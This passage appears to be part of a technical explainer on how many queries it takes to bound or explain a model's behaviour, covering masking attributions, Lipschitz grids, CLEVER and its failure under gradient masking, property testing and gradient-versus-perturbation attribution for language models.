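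CafGa, a tool by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), lets the user choose how to divide the prompt into segments. It sends each masked prompt ten times and counts how often the answer meets a condition, such as containing "no", so it works with APIs that return only text. A prompt with six segments has 64 possible masks, so it takes 640 calls. A prompt divided into 100 words takes up to 22,480 calls, because the KernelSHAP software caps the number of masks at $2d + 2{,}048$ for $d$ segments.

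Segments that are too large can hide the reason for an answer. In one example, GPT-4o mini advised against a restaurant for a customer who disliked raw meat. When whole sentences were scored, the two relevant ones ranked highest, but it was unclear which facts in them mattered. After the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores showed that the model had noticed that the restaurant serves only steak tartare. CafGa's fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes as the highest-scoring segments are removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

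## How many queries does it take to bound a model's behavior over a whole neighborhood?

An explanation that fits random masks well can still miss the one changed prompt that reverses the model's advice. To rule that out, a prober has to bound the largest error over the neighborhood, not just the average error. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, points out that the average error never exceeds the largest one, so a worst-case guarantee also limits the average. A small average does not limit the largest error, since an error of 1 on a millionth of the inputs adds only 0.000001 to the average.

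If outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 random queries are enough to estimate the average output over a neighborhood to within 0.05, with a failure probability of at most 5 percent, however many inputs the model has. But a guarantee at every point can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Covering the neighborhood with a grid

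Suppose that each of $d$ inputs runs from 0 to 1, and that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any single input. The prober wants a map that is within $\epsilon$ of the true output everywhere. She divides each axis into $m$ equal intervals, which cuts the unit cube into $m^d$ small cubes, and queries the center of each one. Her map gives every point the output of the nearest center. No point is more than $1/(2m)$ from that center, so the error is at most $L/(2m)$. To bring this down to $\epsilon$ she needs $m = L/(2\epsilon)$, rounded up to a whole number, and the total is

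$$T = \left(\frac{L}{2\epsilon}\right)^d.$$

The toy lender has one input and $L = 1.5$, so 15 queries are enough to estimate its approval probability to within 0.05 at every income. The next table shows how many queries are needed with more inputs when $L/\epsilon = 10$, or five queries per axis.

| Inputs | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 95 trillion |
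| 100 | $8 \times 10^{69}$ |

Halving the tolerance multiplies the count by $2^d$, so ten inputs would then take 10 billion queries.

Shrinking the neighborhood can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If each input can vary over a range of width $w$, the count is $(Lw/2\epsilon)^d$, and once $Lw$ is no more than $2\epsilon$, a single query at the center is enough for any number of inputs. With $L = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.1, one query is enough if each input can move by up to 0.01 in either direction. If each can move by up to 0.02, ten inputs require 1,024 queries and a hundred require about $10^{30}$.

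Often the prober only wants to rule out one outcome, and a single query can be enough for that too. At an income of 0.2, the lender's approval probability is 0.104. It rises by at most 1.5 times the change in income, so it can't reach 0.5 at any income below 0.46. For a classifier, the margin is the gap between the scores of the top label and a rival label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the rival cannot overtake the top label unless the input moves by more than the margin divided by $L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of that gap. When $L$ is known and the margin is wide, a guarantee therefore takes few queries.

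### A bump between the queries

Without a margin to rely on, no cleverer choice of inputs beats the grid. Suppose that every query returns 0, and that some point $c$ is farther than $\epsilon/L$ from all the queried points. Call its distance to the nearest one $\rho$, and consider the function

$$b(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; L(\rho - \|x - c\|)\bigr).$$

This is a bump that rises to $L\rho > \epsilon$ at $c$ and falls to zero before reaching any queried point. Its Lipschitz constant is $L$, as the prober assumed. Both $b$ and $-b$ fit all the answers she received, so her map's value at $c$ is off by more than $\epsilon$ for at least one of them.

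She can exclude such bumps only if every point has a query within $\epsilon/L$. Each query covers a cube with sides of $2\epsilon/L$, and covering the unit cube takes at least $(L/2\epsilon)^d$ of these, the same number as the grid uses. Adaptive querying doesn't help, because as long as every answer is zero, an adaptive strategy makes the same queries as one fixed in advance. Choosing queries at random doesn't help either. If someone hides a bump of height $\epsilon$ in one of the 9.8 million small cubes at random, a million queries touch at most a million cubes and have about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

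Finding only the highest output also takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) analyzes the gap between the true maximum and the best output found after $n$ queries. In the worst case, even the best possible method has an average gap on the order of $L\,n^{-1/d}$, so halving the gap takes about $2^d$ times as many queries.

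Malherbe and Vayatis concede that the functions behind this lower bound, which are flat except for a spike, are of little practical interest. Their algorithm LIPO takes advantage of better-behaved functions by skipping every point whose output cannot match the best one so far. For example, if $L = 1$ and the best output is 0.8, a query that returns 0.2 rules out all points within 0.6 of the queried point. When the function falls away from a single peak at a steady rate, the gap shrinks almost exponentially with the number of queries.

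The constants in that result still grow exponentially with $d$. Even in the most favorable case, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{17}$ queries for ten inputs before the guaranteed gap shrinks to a third of its starting value. LIPO may do much better in practice, and it never does worse than random search, but a prober who needs a guarantee can't count on the better performance.

A complete map would also be too long to use. Rao proves that for Lipschitz functions in general, the length of the shortest accurate description grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

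### What smoothness changes

A smooth function cannot hide as tall a bump. If only the slope has a limit, a bump of half-width $\rho$ can reach a height proportional to $\rho$. If the slope can't change quickly either, the bump has to start gently and round off at the top, and its height is at most proportional to $\rho^2$. With limits on all derivatives up to order $s$, the height is at most proportional to $\rho^s$. The prober can therefore space her queries about $\epsilon^{1/s}$ apart, fit a polynomial in each small cube, and get by with on the order of

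$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{d/s}$$

queries. The next table gives this number for a tolerance of 0.01, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Derivatives with a limit | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{20}$ | $10^{200}$ |
| 2 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{100}$ |
| 4 | 100,000 | $10^{50}$ |
| 10 | 100 | $10^{20}$ |

Smoothness greatly reduces the number of queries, but $s$ has to grow with $d$ to keep the exponent small. The constants also grow. With ten inputs and $s = 10$, the polynomial in a single small cube has 92,378 coefficients, so the 100 in the table is far too low. A ReLU network stays in the first row because of its kinks.

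Limits on derivatives of every order are still not enough. Suppose each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the prober knows that the output and its partial derivatives of every order also lie between −1 and 1. Consider functions such as $2x_1x_3 - x_2$, which are weighted sums of products in which no input appears twice. With $d$ inputs, there are $2^d$ such products, counting the constant, so a function of this kind has $2^d$ free coefficients.

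Every query that returns 0 puts one linear equation on these coefficients. With fewer than $2^d$ queries, some function $p$ of this kind satisfies all the equations without being zero everywhere, and rescaling makes its largest absolute value exactly 1. Its slope in any input is half the difference between its values at the two ends of that input's range, so it also lies between −1 and 1. The same reasoning applies to the higher derivatives. Both $p$ and $-p$ fit the answers, so the prober's map is off by at least 1 somewhere for one of them. She could have matched that accuracy without any queries by reporting 0 everywhere.

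With two inputs, for instance, $x_1x_2$ is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 1 at (1, 1). To improve on that map of zeros, the prober needs at least 1,048,576 queries with 20 inputs and at least $10^{30}$ with 100. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

### Can the prober measure $L$?

The grid and single-query guarantees both require a value for $L$. Any two queries give a lower bound on it, because the change in output divided by the distance between the inputs can't exceed $L$. If the prober queries the toy lender at incomes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the steepest slope between neighboring incomes is 1.48, just below the true maximum of 1.5.

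The same 11 queries do not give an upper bound on $L$. Suppose a software fault raises the approval probability by 0.5 at an income of 0.4325, and the effect falls to zero 0.0005 away on either side. The true $L$ is then about 1,000, but the queries still give 1.48. Even 1,000 random queries would miss the fault 37 percent of the time. Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on $L$ without sampling every point.

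Despite its title, Keslin's paper constructs a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$, for outputs with random noise. The bound is the smallest Lipschitz constant for which some function still plausibly fits the noisy answers. The true $L$ is above this value with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, and the value approaches $L$ as the number of points grows. Keslin suggests lowering the 95 percent so that the estimate exceeds $L$ more often. This raises the estimate, but the prober still wouldn't know how often it is high enough.

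Malherbe and Vayatis show that when the Lipschitz constant $L$ is unknown, for any algorithm and any number of queries, the gap between the true maximum and the best output found can be arbitrarily large for some Lipschitz function.

An assumption about curvature does give an upper bound. If the prober knows that $\beta = 6$ for the lender, then the slope anywhere between two incomes 0.1 apart is at most 0.3 above the average slope between them, so $L$ is at most 1.78. But she can't measure $\beta$ from a finite number of queries either, for the same reason. In the example with the fault, $\beta$ would be far above 6.

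### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

Statisticians have a way to guess at a maximum they haven't observed. They draw the sample in batches and record the largest value in each. As the batches grow, the distribution of these batch maxima, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families, if it settles down at all. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has an upper end point $a$, and the probability that a batch maximum is below $y$ is

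$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

where $b$ sets the spread and $c$ the shape. Fitting this curve to the batch maxima gives an estimate of $a$, which serves as the estimate of $L$.

In 1996, Wood and Zhang applied this idea to slopes between pairs of points on functions of one variable. Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, applies it to gradients of neural networks. It takes 500 batches of 1,024 random points near a picture, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and fits the curve to the largest length from each batch. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by the estimated $L$, capped at a preset maximum. It estimates how far the picture can move before another label could overtake the top one.

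That makes 512,000 gradients for each picture and rival label. Computing them from the weights took about 74 minutes for InceptionV3 on a 2017 graphics card. Weng and colleagues found that a fifth or even a tenth of the batches was usually enough. Someone who can only query the model needs 268,204 calls to estimate each gradient by forward differences, or 137 billion calls for all 512,000.

Measuring the slope between a random pair of inputs takes far fewer queries, just two, but such slopes badly underestimate $L$ when the model has many input variables, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear function of 3,072 variables, the size of a small color picture, the steepest of 512,000 random slopes is typically about 9 percent of the gradient's length.

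Weng and colleagues compared both estimates with an attack, which searches for a small change that makes the network choose a given wrong label. The distance to the changed input is an upper limit on the true safe distance, so a valid guarantee must be lower. The table shows average straight-line distances for randomly chosen wrong labels.

| Network | Distance needed by the attack | CLEVER | Slopes between pairs |
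|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.01 | 1.23 | 9.62 |
| Small color pictures | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.50 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | – |
| MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.44 | – |

The slope method would classify the small color pictures as safe at almost seven times the distance at which the attack succeeded. CLEVER's averages are all below the attack's, but for 23 percent of the InceptionV3 pictures, the individual score was higher than the distance at which the attack succeeded, so CLEVER must have underestimated $L$. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the score was too high for 2 percent of the pictures.

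### Where the estimate fails

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a model that defeats CLEVER completely. Take any network $g$ that reacts strongly to small changes, and round each input up to the nearest of 255 levels before passing it on:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}.$$

The rounding function $h$ is a staircase with about as many levels as ordinary image files use to store brightness, so it hardly affects a picture. But $h$ is flat except at the jumps, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the model as constant and gives it the best possible score, although the model is as easy to fool as before.

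A staircase with jumps isn't Lipschitz, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that are. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up one thousandth of each step, they are 1,000 times as steep as the original slope, but a random input value has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on one. Narrower ramps make the true $L$ larger and random samples less likely to reveal it. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this happens. Goodfellow notes that an estimate of a bound, such as CLEVER's, may not be a valid bound.

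Comparing outputs would expose this trick, because a prober who takes steps of 0.05 crosses about 13 stairs at a time and measures the overall trend. She would still miss any spike much narrower than the spacing of her queries.

In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) checked CLEVER against a method with guaranteed error limits. Their program reads the network's weights and calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For a box of inputs, it computes a range that must contain every slope in the box. It then splits the box into smaller ones, discards those that can't contain the steepest slope, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

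One test tracked $L$ during the training of a small network with one input and 3,000 hidden units. CLEVER's estimate was about 127 at epoch 251, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and below 4 at every other epoch. The guaranteed value at epoch 251 was 2.446, so CLEVER's estimate was too high by a factor of 52. No gradient can exceed $L$, so this error almost certainly came from the fitted curve and not from the samples. The largest observed slope is always a lower bound on $L$, but an estimate from extreme-value fitting may not be.

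CLEVER's estimates were usually slightly too low, with an average error of about −1 percent. In a second test, on a tiny region where two kinks of a two-input network cross, its estimate was 13 percent too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

### Bounds for large networks

Zhou and colleagues' program halves a box along every input at once, which gives $2^d$ new boxes, so it can handle only about ten inputs when it has to split. Even with the weights, the problem isn't easy in general. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

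For large networks, a developer can calculate an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. This bound is often far too high because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. According to the review, if these directions were random and independent, the true constant of a very wide network with $N$ layers would be lower than the product by a factor of about $\pi^{N-1}$, or about $10^{24}$ for 50 layers. In trained networks the directions are not independent, so the real factor may be quite different.

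Small errors in the constants also multiply across layers. Earlier work used 1 as the constant of the sigmoid, a common S-shaped unit, and Luo and colleagues correct it to ¼. With ten layers of sigmoids, the old value makes the bound about a million times too high.

Even optimistic estimates of $L$ would support guarantees only for tiny changes to an image. When every pixel could change at once, the average CLEVER score for the three large image networks was about 0.002, on a scale where a pixel's full range is 1. The smallest pixel change that an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004, roughly twice that score.

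### Testing for rare violations

A prober who can accept a few exceptions needs far fewer queries. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, is about distinguishing functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it. Suppose each of $d$ inputs can take $r$ evenly spaced values, and call the function Lipschitz if moving one input to an adjacent value never changes the output by more than 1. (Rescaling the output covers any other limit.) The function is $\epsilon$-far from Lipschitz if at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of its $r^d$ outputs would have to change to make it Lipschitz.

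The tester must accept a Lipschitz function with a probability of at least 2/3, and reject one that is $\epsilon$-far with at least the same probability. In between, either verdict is allowed. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, prove that on the order of

$$\frac{d\log r}{\epsilon}$$

queries are enough. With 10 inputs, 100 values each and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 6,600 queries if the constant factor is 1, for a grid of $10^{20}$ points.

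Their tester picks random pairs of points that differ in one input by a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). It rejects the function if any pair's outputs differ by more than the distance between its points. The longer distances catch functions that break this rule in only one place. If a function of one input jumps by 1,000 between values 50 and 51, half of its 100 outputs would have to change to satisfy the rule. Yet only one of the 99 neighboring pairs breaks it, compared with almost half of the pairs 32 values apart.

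This doesn't contradict the bump argument, because a function with one narrow bump is not far from Lipschitz. If a single output out of $10^{20}$ is wrong, the tester will almost certainly accept. To be sure of catching it, the prober would have to set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-20}$, which by the formula would take more queries than the grid has points.

Masks are the case $r = 2$, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ queries, or 10,000 for 100 pieces and $\epsilon = 0.01$. But the definition of "far" weights all $10^{30}$ masks equally, and nearly all of them remove about half the input. The model could break the rule on all 5,051 masks that remove at most two pieces and still pass.

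The prober can address this by changing how she weights the masks. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) cites a tester whose number of queries stays proportional to $d$ whenever each piece is kept or removed independently of the others. For example, keeping each of 100 pieces with 98 percent probability concentrates the test on inputs that lack about two pieces. Lange and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with $d$ for arbitrary weightings.

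The tester rejects a model after a single violation, so noise from random answers will make it reject models that are Lipschitz. To prevent this, the prober has to average the measured probabilities or tolerate small violations.

### Why tolerating exceptions costs more

Few real models satisfy a chosen Lipschitz limit everywhere, and the standard tester may reject a model that breaks it only rarely. A tolerant tester must accept functions that are close to Lipschitz and reject those that are far from it. It therefore has to estimate how many outputs would need to change to make the function Lipschitz, whereas the standard tester only has to find one violation.

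Counting violations doesn't show how far a function is from Lipschitz, meaning the share of its outputs that would have to change, because two functions with the same share of violating pairs can differ in that distance by a factor of 100. Suppose an input has 100 pieces, and removing the first always lowers the output by 3 while removing any other has no effect. Only the 1 percent of neighboring pairs that differ in the first piece break the limit, but half of all outputs would have to change. A second function is constant except for outputs that are far off on 0.5 percent of the masks, no two of them neighbors. Each wrong output makes all 100 of its pairs break the limit, so 1 percent of pairs are again in violation, but correcting 0.5 percent of the outputs is enough.

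Lange and colleagues get around this with a local filter. Given an input $x$, the filter queries the model at $x$ and at other points, then returns a corrected output $g(x)$. With high probability, $g$ is a Lipschitz function that differs from $f$ on at most twice as many inputs as the closest Lipschitz function does. The share of random inputs on which $g$ and $f$ differ then gives a rough estimate of how far $f$ is from being Lipschitz.

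The filter needs many queries because it must search for outputs that conflict with $f(x)$. If all outputs lie between 0 and $R$, any conflicting input differs from $x$ in fewer than $R$ pieces, which leaves at most about $d^R$ candidates. Suppose the output is a probability and the prober allows each piece to change it by up to 0.25. After rescaling so that the permitted change is 1, $R$ is 4, and with 100 pieces there are 166,751 masks to check around a single input. If she allows a change of only 0.01 per piece, $R$ is 100 and the search covers practically every mask. Lange and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially in $R$ for any such filter.

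By exploiting further properties of Lipschitz functions, they built the first tolerant tester for masks that beats trying them all. It distinguishes functions that are $\epsilon$-close to Lipschitz from those that are $2.01\epsilon$-far, for outputs of any range, with a number of queries on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d^{\,O\left(\sqrt{d\log(d/\epsilon)}\right)}.$$

This grows much more slowly than $2^d$ for large $d$, but it's of little use for prompts of ordinary length. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the unspecified constant in the exponent set to 1, the formula gives fewer queries than the $2^d$ possible masks only when the prompt has more than roughly 1,200 pieces.

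A filter can also enforce a limit instead of testing for one. Lange and colleagues designed theirs partly for privacy systems, which add random noise to a statistic in proportion to its Lipschitz constant. If an analyst understated that constant, the system would add too little noise and leak personal data. With the filter, the system adds noise to the corrected output, so the privacy guarantee no longer depends on the analyst's figure being correct. An AI developer could in principle put a filter between a model and its users in the same way, but every answer would require many model calls.

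## When is sampling perturbations better than computing a gradient?

Every query count so far assumes that the prober sees only outputs. A developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, can compute the gradient directly, and the computation required hardly depends on the number of inputs. But the gradient doesn't always measure what they want to know, and some systems don't have a usable gradient.

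### How one backward pass gives every slope

A neural network computes its output through a long sequence of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications. Reverse-mode differentiation, called backpropagation in machine learning, runs this sequence forward and stores the intermediate results. It then works backward from the output to find how much the output changes per unit of change in each intermediate result.

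For the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), the forward pass computes $a = x_1 \cdot x_1 = 1$, $b = x_1 \cdot x_2 = 2$, $c = 3b = 6$ and $f = a + c = 7$. The backward pass then takes four steps.

1. Since $f = a + c$, the slope of $f$ is 1 with respect to both $a$ and $c$.
2. Since $c = 3b$, the slope with respect to $b$ is 3.
3. Since $b = x_1 \cdot x_2$, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the slope for $x_1$ and 3 × 1 = 3 to the slope for $x_2$.
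4. Since $a = x_1 \cdot x_1$, it adds another 2 × 1 = 2 to the slope for $x_1$.

The result is (8, 3), which central differences needed four queries to find.

Each multiplication in the forward pass leads to at most two multiplications and two additions in the backward pass, so the two passes together take at most five operations for each original one, however many inputs there are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same factor for polynomials, citing the Baur–Strassen theorem of 1983. For functions in general, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives an upper bound of six times the computation needed for the function, and typically two to three times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as a common figure.

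The proof that a gradient takes at least $d + 1$ queries covers only methods that use nothing but outputs, so this doesn't contradict it. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a similar case in optimization, where interior-point methods outperform the best possible black-box methods by using the problem's internal structure.

For InceptionV3, computing a gradient by backpropagation takes about as much compute as a few forward passes, while estimating it by forward differences takes 268,204 forward passes. Weng and colleagues computed 512,000 gradients of that network in about 74 minutes, or about 9 milliseconds each. If a forward pass took a third of that time, forward differences would need about 13 minutes for a single gradient.

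Gradients also have an advantage on long prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors by a small Qwen model on agent tasks with prompts averaging 12,374 tokens. They used a modified gradient rule that scores every token in one backward pass, while removing each token in turn would take 12,375 calls. Their method explains why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one, so it needs a clear pair of such tokens. They found one for only 17 percent of the failures on these tasks.

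### What a backward pass requires

The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the program must either store or recompute them, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains. If a network has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,000 numbers at every layer, a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 1.28 billion numbers. These take up 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and real networks produce several such sets of numbers per layer. During a black-box query, the program can discard each layer's numbers once the next layer has used them, so it holds only about 80 megabytes of these numbers at a time.

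One backward pass gives the gradient of only one output number. A single pass is enough for the probability of a whole answer, but separate gradients for the probability of each token in a 300-token answer take 300 passes. One forward pass on a masked prompt gives the new probabilities of all 300 tokens. If the prompt has only six segments, trying all 64 masks takes less compute than computing 300 gradients.

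An API customer can't run a backward pass because she has no access to the weights. Even for someone who has the weights, some systems contain steps with no usable gradient. A language model may draw a token at random, send a request to a search engine or pass its answer through a rule-based filter. An auditor can differentiate the answer with respect to the documents that the search returned, but not with respect to the choice of documents. Changing the user's question and rerunning the whole system captures both how the search results change and how the model uses them.

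### Where gradients mislead

Suppose a lender sorts incomes into bands 0.1 wide and raises the probability of approval by 0.1 at each new band. The graph of approval probability against income is a staircase with an average slope of 1. The table compares the gradient with forward differences at two incomes in the same band.

| Income | Approval probability | Gradient | Difference, step 0.01 | Difference, step 0.25 |
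|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.395 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 |

The gradient is correct, since a tiny raise changes nothing for either applicant, but it wrongly suggests that income doesn't matter. The difference over the small step is either 0 or 10, depending on whether the step crosses the edge of a band. The difference over the large step is close to the trend, and in general a difference over a step $h$ is within $0.1/h$ of the trend.

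Averaging gradients over many incomes doesn't help. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a function that jumps once from 0 to 1. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the average is also zero, and the lack of spread makes it look perfectly precise. Averaged differences give the correct slope of the smoothed function. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also proves that averaged gradients don't converge to the right value when a function has jumps.

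If steep ramps replace the jumps, as in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER, the average gradient is correct in theory, but samples rarely land on a ramp. With ramps 0.0001 wide, the true average is 1, but 100 sampled gradients will all be zero about 90 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 100,000 gradients, but only about 900 differences over steps of 0.01.

Saturation causes a similar problem on smooth functions. Suppose a classifier gives a film review one point for each positive word and converts the total $s$ into a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. With ten positive words, the probability is 0.99995 and the slope for each word is only 0.000045. Removing one word hardly changes the probability either, but removing all ten lowers it to 0.5. Someone who can read $s$ avoids the problem here, because the slope of $s$ is 1 for every word. But units inside a network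 can also saturate, and reading a different output doesn't fix that.

The gradient of a jagged function can be large without reflecting the function's overall trend. The earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ has a slope of 3 at zero but a trend of 1. The mismatch can be much larger in long chains of steps because their slopes multiply. If each of 50 steps stretches small changes by a factor of 1.5, the final slope is about 600 million. But if the output stays between 0 and 1, a slope estimated from two inputs 0.1 apart can't exceed 10. For this reason, Suh and colleagues found that gradients can vary more than sampled differences in chaotic systems, although they vary less on most smooth functions.

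### SmoothGrad and LIME estimate the same slope

SmoothGrad reduces the effect of jaggedness by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. Its long-run result is the same as that of continuous LIME, the regression on noisy inputs described earlier. For one input with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Agarwal and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2},$$

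where $a$ is the noisy input. The left side is what SmoothGrad estimates, and the right side is the slope of the best-fitting line. The proof uses integration by parts, which moves the derivative from $f$ to the bell curve of the noise. With several inputs, the same equation holds for each one.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts in this form requires a function without jumps. On the staircase with $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad gives 0 while continuous LIME gives 1.00. Suh and colleagues' proof that averaged gradients are correct explicitly requires a limit on how fast the system can change, which rules out jumps.

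Where the two methods agree, they can still differ greatly in cost. Leaving out an unspecified constant, the bound for SmoothGrad is

$$n \ge \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $G$ is the maximum length of the gradient. With 100 inputs, $G = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 760 gradients. The corresponding bound for continuous LIME, with $\sigma$ and $\|x\|$ equal to 1, was about 76,000 queries. The hidden constants may differ and both bounds are pessimistic, but SmoothGrad also converged faster in the experiments. This is plausible because each gradient supplies 100 slopes and each query only one number.

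The noise width $\sigma$ affects both methods in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the explanations of two inputs differ by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the inputs. With $G = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, explanations of inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.05 raises that limit to 1, so two nearly identical inputs may have completely different explanations.

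On continuous functions, gradient methods and perturbation methods differ mainly in how much computation they need and which neighborhood they use. A raw gradient describes an infinitely small neighborhood. SmoothGrad and continuous LIME sample points around the input within a chosen width, while random masks produce inputs that lack about half their pieces. Gradient-based and mask-based scores may therefore disagree only because they describe different neighborhoods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

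### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses slopes to account for a large change. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the slopes along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

On a smooth function, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do. In the review with ten positive words, using a baseline with none, each word gets about 0.05, and together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.99995. Most of this rise comes from the slopes near the baseline, because the probability isn't saturated there.

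A program approximates the integral with a limited number of gradients, often between ten and a few hundred. This takes more computation than a single gradient, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of pieces. The method fails on the staircase, where every slope along the path is zero, so the scores can't add up to the change in output. For language models, the path also passes through mixtures of a word's embedding and the baseline that don't correspond to any actual word.

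### Inputs the model has never seen

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually care about removing or substantially changing part of an input, while a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. But the paper also criticizes perturbations that insert blanks or random tokens, because the model wasn't trained on such text. The placeholders in the SPEX tests caused the same problem for Llama.

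Sarpong and Commey return to $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) and suppose that the two inputs are always equal in the real data. The masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then never occur. The function $x_1^2$ equals $x_1x_2$ on all the real data, but with a baseline of (0, 0) its Shapley values are (1, 0) instead of (½, ½). Gradients also differ between the two functions. They are (2, 0) for $x_1^2$ and (1, 1) for $x_1x_2$, because changing one input alone, even slightly, also produces an input that never occurs in the real data.

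One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so masked prompts are no longer unusual inputs. The model scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This doesn't help someone probing an existing model with ordinary training, unless the developer is willing to fine-tune it on masked text.

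A prober can instead replace each word with plausible alternatives. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace a token with every other token in the vocabulary and weight each replacement by how likely the model considers it in that position. The token's score is

$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}.$$

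With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, trying every replacement for each token in a 30-token prompt requires the model to score 3.84 million texts. The calculation took hours of GPU time even for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely replacements, which would reduce the computation, but they haven't yet tested this.

### Direct comparisons on language models

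Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran gradient and perturbation methods on the same models. Saliency uses the raw gradient, and input × gradient multiplies that gradient by the token's embedding. ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from a smaller language model and measures how the output changes. Value Zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect.

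The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with times in seconds per film review on one GPU. For the deletion score, Huang and Chan removed the highest-ranked tokens first, 5 percent at a time, and recorded how often the model's label changed. For the insertion score, they added tokens back in the same order, so a lower score is better. Both scores are averages over film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and yes/no questions about a passage.

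| Method | Seconds | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Input × gradient | 0.63 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Random scores | – | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Value Zeroing took 72 times as long as saliency and had the best average deletion score in the table, but input × gradient beat it on insertion. The scores also differed widely between tasks. On film reviews, Value Zeroing had a deletion score of 0.262, while saliency's 0.168 was below the 0.177 for random scores. On the yes/no questions, saliency did better than Value Zeroing, 0.296 to 0.249.

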